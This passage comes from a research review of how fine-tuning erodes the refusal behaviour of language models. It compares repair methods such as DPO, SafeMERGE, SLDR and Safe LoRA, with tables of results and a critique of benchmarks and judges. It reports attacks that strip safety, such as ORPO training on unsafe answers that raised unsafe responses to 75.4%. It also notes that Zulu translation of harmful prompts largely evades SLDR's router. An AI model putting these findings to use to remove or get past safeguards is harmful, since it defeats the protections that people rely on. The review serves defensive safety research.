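Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the task loss from 0.69 to 0.11 but raises the safety loss from 0.69 to 2.30. The weighted sum wL_task + (1 − w)L_safety is smallest at p = w, so changing w only trades one loss against the other. No method can lower both losses at once, because the two datasets contradict each other.

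A flexible enough model can learn both a new task and refusals if the two datasets share no prompts. For example, learning to solve school mathematics problems doesn't require a model to stop refusing requests for bomb-making instructions. The damage to refusals comes from how training changes the weights that both behaviours use. Medical training is a harder case, because a question about a lethal dose can closely resemble a legitimate question about a safe one.

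Limiting how far fine-tuning can move a model from its aligned weights also limits the damage to safety. If the safety loss rises by at most 0.2 per unit of movement, it rises by at most 0.6 for a model that stays within 3 units. The same limit stops the model from learning a task that needs a move of 5 units. The actual damage can be less than 0.6 because it depends on the direction of the move as well as its length. In the first two-weight model, raising the second weight by 3 taught the task without affecting safety, while lowering the first weight by 3 would have undone alignment entirely. A distance limit can therefore guarantee some safety, but it does not mean that further learning must reduce safety.

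### Retraining a model that someone has broken

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares six training methods for removing a model's safety and for restoring it. Four train the model to imitate sample responses: LoRA, QLoRA (LoRA on a compressed model), AdaLoRA (which gives some matrices a higher rank than others) and IA3 (which only rescales signals inside the model). The other two, direct preference optimization (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), train it on pairs of better and worse responses. ORPO also trains it to imitate the better response.

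The team trained four models on up to 390 unsafe answers, then retrained two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on 500 or 950 examples from public safety datasets. They asked each model 1,900 harmful questions, and three judge models assessed every response by majority vote. They measured utility as the average score on four general benchmarks.

ORPO was the most effective attack, raising the average share of unsafe responses from 28.8% to 75.4%. Full fine-tuning raised it to 71.1%, LoRA to 59.0% and DPO to 41.6%. ORPO did more damage than full fine-tuning while training less than 1% as many parameters, so the number of trained parameters doesn't determine how much safety a model loses.

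Among the repair methods, DPO reduced Llama's unsafe responses the most, except when the attacker had used LoRA or QLoRA. It also reduced utility the most. The team describe this loss as slight in their summary but as notable in their results for Llama, while Gemma's utility barely changed. LoRA also caused a large loss when the team used it with the smaller safety dataset to retrain a Llama model that had gone through the IA3 attack. The model's utility score fell from 77.5 to 55.8.

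The team suggests that imitation overfits to the wording of the safety data, while DPO teaches the model what makes one response safer than another. In these datasets, the better response of a pair may still be poor, so copying it could teach bad habits. Perhaps for this reason, retraining sometimes harmed Gemma. Most attacked copies of Gemma had stayed mostly safe, and retraining them with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe.

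The imitation methods used a learning rate of 0.0002 and the preference methods 0.00003, and the team largely kept to default settings. Different settings might have let DPO restore as much safety with less loss of usefulness, so the experiment doesn't show that this loss was necessary for safety.

Zhang and colleagues also broke and repaired the same Llama model five times with ORPO. Each attack did less damage than the one before, but each repair also restored less safety, and utility declined modestly. A company that repairs its model after every round of fine-tuning could therefore face problems that a test of a single repair would miss.

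### Many repairs under one test

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) put dozens of repairs and defences into one software library and scored them with the same tests. The library, SafeTune, is unrelated to the training method of the same name that mixes safety examples into the user's data.

The team fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, using one pass of LoRA. They measured safety as the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful prompts, which fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. Training on mathematics lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, so a repair tested only on mathematics would have had little damage to undo. Training on Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44 points. The effect of training on code ranged from 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B to 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B.

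The next table gives refusal rates for three kinds of intervention. Task arithmetic adds a safety vector to the finished model, as in RESTA. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning with a defence in place. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the finished model to make harmful answers less likely.

| Model and data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
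| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The ranking of the methods changes from row to row, and many of the repaired models refuse more than the original did. All seven sets contain harmful prompts, so the score can't distinguish careful refusals from indiscriminate ones like those in the DINM experiment. Seth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and built an over-refusal test into the library, but published no results from it for these models.

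The usefulness results are also incomplete, with full task scores for only the first two rows. The trade-off between safety and usefulness therefore can't be judged for NPO's best results, both on code. In those first two rows, SafeGrad made the models safer and more accurate than plain fine-tuning did, by 8.9 points on mathematics and 10.1 points on law. Gains this large show that plain fine-tuning was suboptimal there, and it may have taught the models little or even harmed them. Another method, SCRUB, reduced mathematics accuracy to zero.

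A medical test allows a fuller comparison. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and set the strength of each repair separately. The sets of harmful requests included HarmBench and AdvBench.

| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
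| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMERGE, which repairs only selected layers, matched or beat the other two repairs on all three measures, so it offered the best trade-off of the three for this model. The gap between SafeMERGE and RESTA is consistent with earlier results from SafeMERGE's developers. The strength of the repair mattered even more than the choice of method. At full strength, task arithmetic left the same kind of clinical model with 13.5% refusals and 20.7% accuracy, both far worse than with no repair. In the SPF experiments, too, no single weight on the safety loss suited every task.

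All these figures come from single runs, so small differences between the methods may be chance.

### SLDR: repairing two layers and choosing when to use the repair

The two-layer repair of Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, keeps almost all task accuracy by switching itself off for ordinary prompts. SLDR stands for selective layers recovery and dynamic routing. It starts by scaling the weights of one layer of the original model up and down by a fraction α, either 10% or 20%, and counting refusals of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill time". The layer's score is the larger of the two values of

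(refusals when scaled up − refusals when scaled down) / α

In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 scored +200, which could mean 20 extra refusals at α = 0.1 or 40 at α = 0.2. Layer 12 scored −185, so strengthening it made the model refuse less. SLDR selects the layers with the highest and lowest scores. After the user fine-tunes the model, SLDR trains a LoRA adapter on only those two layers, using 100 harmful prompts with safe responses.

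For each new prompt, SLDR compares the model's activation with activations from known harmful and harmless prompts. If the new activation is closer on average to the harmful ones, SLDR turns the adapter on. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers without it.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 training examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The share of harmful examples ranged from 0% to 20%. The table gives harmful responses after training on harmless data alone, followed by averages across all five shares. Antidote prunes harmful weights, Panacea adds a perturbation to the weights, BDS scores the training examples to limit the influence of harmful ones, and STAR-DSS uses safety signals to adjust the training loss. One-shot repair is the single-refusal method from *Safety at One Shot*.

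| Method | Harmful responses, harmless data | Harmful responses, average | Task accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.60% | 11.54% | 92.39% |
| Lisa | 1.50% | 1.70% | 74.17% |
| Antidote | 1.50% | 1.50% | 84.86% |
| Panacea | 1.20% | 5.20% | 89.29% |
| STAR-DSS | 1.60% | 1.52% | 85.48% |
| BDS | 1.10% | 1.68% | 91.79% |
| One-shot repair | 3.40% | 4.14% | 90.55% |
| SLDR | 0.10% | 0.08% | 92.32% |

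On these figures, several older methods are suboptimal. BDS was slightly safer than Lisa and almost 18 points more accurate. When all the data was harmless, plain fine-tuning produced only 1.60% harmful responses, so there was little harm to reduce. Lisa lowered that figure by a tenth of a point but cut accuracy from 92.4% to 73.7%.

Lisa's large loss doesn't occur in every test. On school mathematics with 10% harmful data, Lisa reached 76.7% accuracy with 1.5% harmful responses, compared with 72.1% and 12.3% for plain fine-tuning. SLDR gave no harmful responses but was less accurate than Lisa. Its accuracy was the same as plain fine-tuning's because it passes mathematics problems to the unrepaired model.

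SLDR's developers ran the rival methods themselves and got much worse results for the one-shot repair than the repair's own developers did. The repair's developers had reported no harmful answers from Llama-3.1 and almost no change in task performance. In the SLDR comparison, the repair raised harmful responses from 15.75% to 22.50% on one outside set of harmful prompts. The two teams used different data and tests, so both results may be correct. But a rival method may be run under conditions that don't suit it, as SaLoRA was in NeWTral's comparison.

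The choice of layers seems to matter less than the name SLDR suggests. On Qwen2.5-7B, training the two selected layers left 0.2% of responses harmful, and training the other layers instead left 0.9%. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.1% and 0.2%. Accuracy barely changed in either model.

Routing made a much larger difference to usefulness. It raised the accuracy of a model that sorted news articles from 72.7% with the adapter always on to 84.3%, while harmful responses rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. The safety training still interfered with the task, but applying it only to suspicious prompts avoided most of the accuracy loss. HyperSafe, which also leaves the fine-tuned weights alone, had similarly small losses.

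A router can help only if it detects harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues translated harmful prompts into Zulu, SLDR lowered the rate of harmful responses only from 66.8% to 61.5%. Their main tests also don't show how often the router turns on the adapter for harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### How the choice of settings changes the result

Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council ran the most detailed independent test of Safe LoRA. They trained each model for five passes with two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers, then picked the most accurate plain LoRA version. For Safe LoRA, they picked both the most accurate version and the safest. Each cell below gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, then its share of harmful responses.

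| Task | Original | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Science with reasoning | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Science, multiple choice | 76.4% / 5.1% | 85.6% / 6.5% | 85.6% / 5.2% | 82.8% / 1.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 72.0% / 5.1% | 90.8% / 7.8% | 90.7% / 10.0% | 90.4% / 7.1% |

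In the mathematics row, the most accurate version of Safe LoRA more than halved harmful responses and lost less than one point of accuracy, while the safest version lost nearly 19 points. A reader who saw only one of these results could conclude that safety requires giving up almost no accuracy, or a great deal. The safest version was only 0.7 points safer, a difference of about 13 responses out of 1,840, so it is a poor choice for almost any user.

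On science with reasoning, the most accurate Safe LoRA version was worse than plain LoRA on both measures. Safe LoRA's best results may also have benefited from choosing a version for safety, which was not done for plain LoRA. A fairer comparison would show every setting of both methods, so readers could see whether one is better at each level of accuracy.

A method's advantage can also depend on how long training lasts. In these experiments, harmful responses usually increased in the first one or two passes and then declined, while accuracy kept improving. Models were therefore often more damaged after one pass than after five. In the SPF experiments, by contrast, damage from training on database queries kept growing up to 20 passes.

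Lisa is an example of how much a method's results can vary between test set-ups. The next table gives task accuracy with plain fine-tuning and with Lisa, from separate experiments by Entesari and Fazlyab and by SLDR's developers.

| Test | Film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, half the data harmful | 97.3% → 96.8% | 63.3% → 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10% of the data harmful | 92.4% → 74.5% | 72.1% → 76.7% |

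In the first test, Lisa greatly reduced performance on mathematics but barely affected it on film reviews, and in the second the pattern was reversed. The tests used different models, data and settings, so we can't tell which of these caused the reversal. AsFT's results are similarly inconsistent. It kept Entesari and Fazlyab's mathematics model as safe as before, but it was among the defences that Seth and colleagues found barely better than unprotected fine-tuning.

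### How judges and prompts change the result

The measured damage to safety depends on which harmful prompts are used. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that after training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, with the same judge scoring both. Seth and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on medical data refused 79.5% of HarmBench prompts but only 22.1% of AdvBench prompts. Part of this larger gap may come from the judges. A trained model scored the HarmBench responses, while the AdvBench scoring counted only standard refusal openings, so it would miss a polite refusal in unusual words.

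Seth and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which Emaan Bilal Khan and colleagues audited published models intended for high-stakes fields. Even within one model family, safety benchmarks gave conflicting results about the effects of fine-tuning.

General benchmarks can also miss the harm that matters in a particular job. The SafeTune team trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On requests to break fair-lending rules, it fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The published fair-lending rates all fit a test of just 24 prompts, in which the original model would have refused two. The model already refused few of these requests before fine-tuning, and the change in refusals is too small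 to be sure of, although the team describe a collapse.

Judges that measure different things can give conflicting results on whether a model is getting safer. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer responses as harmful after five passes than after one. But compliance rose according to a second judge, which checks whether the model did what was asked. Both results could be correct if the model more often gave harmless answers to harmful requests.

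The system prompt also affects safety results. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rates differed more between system prompts than most of the methods in SLDR's comparison differed from each other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also cite evidence that sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's wording, strongly affects safety scores, and that some models answer harmful requests when these are phrased as multiple-choice questions.

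Meaningless answers can distort measurements of both safety and usefulness. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B had 86.9% accuracy and a harmful-response rate of 48.7%. With the safest version of Safe LoRA, the figures were 84.8% and 4.5%. Much of this apparent safety gain may come from Safe LoRA keeping the model able to write sentences, because without it the model gave single-letter replies that Llama Guard misclassified as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, because a high value can reveal meaningless answers.

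The same problem can make a model look less capable than it is. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, LoRA training on unsafe answers lowered Llama-3.1's score on yes-or-no questions from 85.2% to 66.1%, but 21.6% of its answers didn't follow the required format. If the test marked all of those wrong, the model got about 84% of its properly formatted answers right, almost the same as before. It followed instructions less well, but its reading comprehension may have hardly changed. The study's mathematics scores are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had only 64 problems, so each would count for about 1.6 points.

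### Results from different tests

The table below compares models with and without a given method. The rows use different models, data and judges, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. "Rival" means the developers of a competing method ran the test.

| Method | Model and task | Safety, without → with | Task score, without → with | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Harmful responses 6.9% → 3.2% | 68.5% → 67.8% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues, independent |
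| Safe LoRA, most accurate | Llama-3.1-8B, science with reasoning | Harmful responses 3.6% → 6.7% | 74.1% → 69.9% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues, independent |
| SafeMERGE | Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | HarmBench refusals 57.5% → 72.0% | 50.6% → 53.1% | Seth and colleagues, independent |
| RESTA | Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | HarmBench refusals 57.5% → 60.0% | 50.6% → 46.5% | Seth and colleagues, independent |
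| ORPO retraining, smaller safety dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, broken with ORPO | Unsafe responses 74% → 63% | Modest decline over five rounds | Zhang and colleagues, independent |
| AsFT | Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics | Harmful responses 63.7% → 34.8% | 63.3% → 13.8% | Entesari and Fazlyab, rival |
| Lisa | Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | Harmful responses 11.5% → 1.7% | 92.4% → 74.2% | SLDR's developers, rival |
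| BDS | Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | Harmful responses 11.5% → 1.7% | 92.4% → 91.8% | SLDR's developers, rival |
| One-shot repair | Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | Harmful responses 11.5% → 4.1% | 92.4% → 90.6% | SLDR's developers, rival |
| One-shot repair | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and 100 harmful examples | ASR 93.6% → 0.0% | Change of at most 0.1 points | Its own developers |
| SLDR | Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | Harmful responses 11.5% → 0.1% | 92.4% → 92.3% | Its own developers |
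| SPF | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | ASR 7.6% → 0.0% | 84.9% → 84.7% | Its own developers |
| HyperSafe | Llama-3-8B, 12 datasets | Harmful responses 22.4% → 0.1% | 69.3% → 68.5% | Its own developers |
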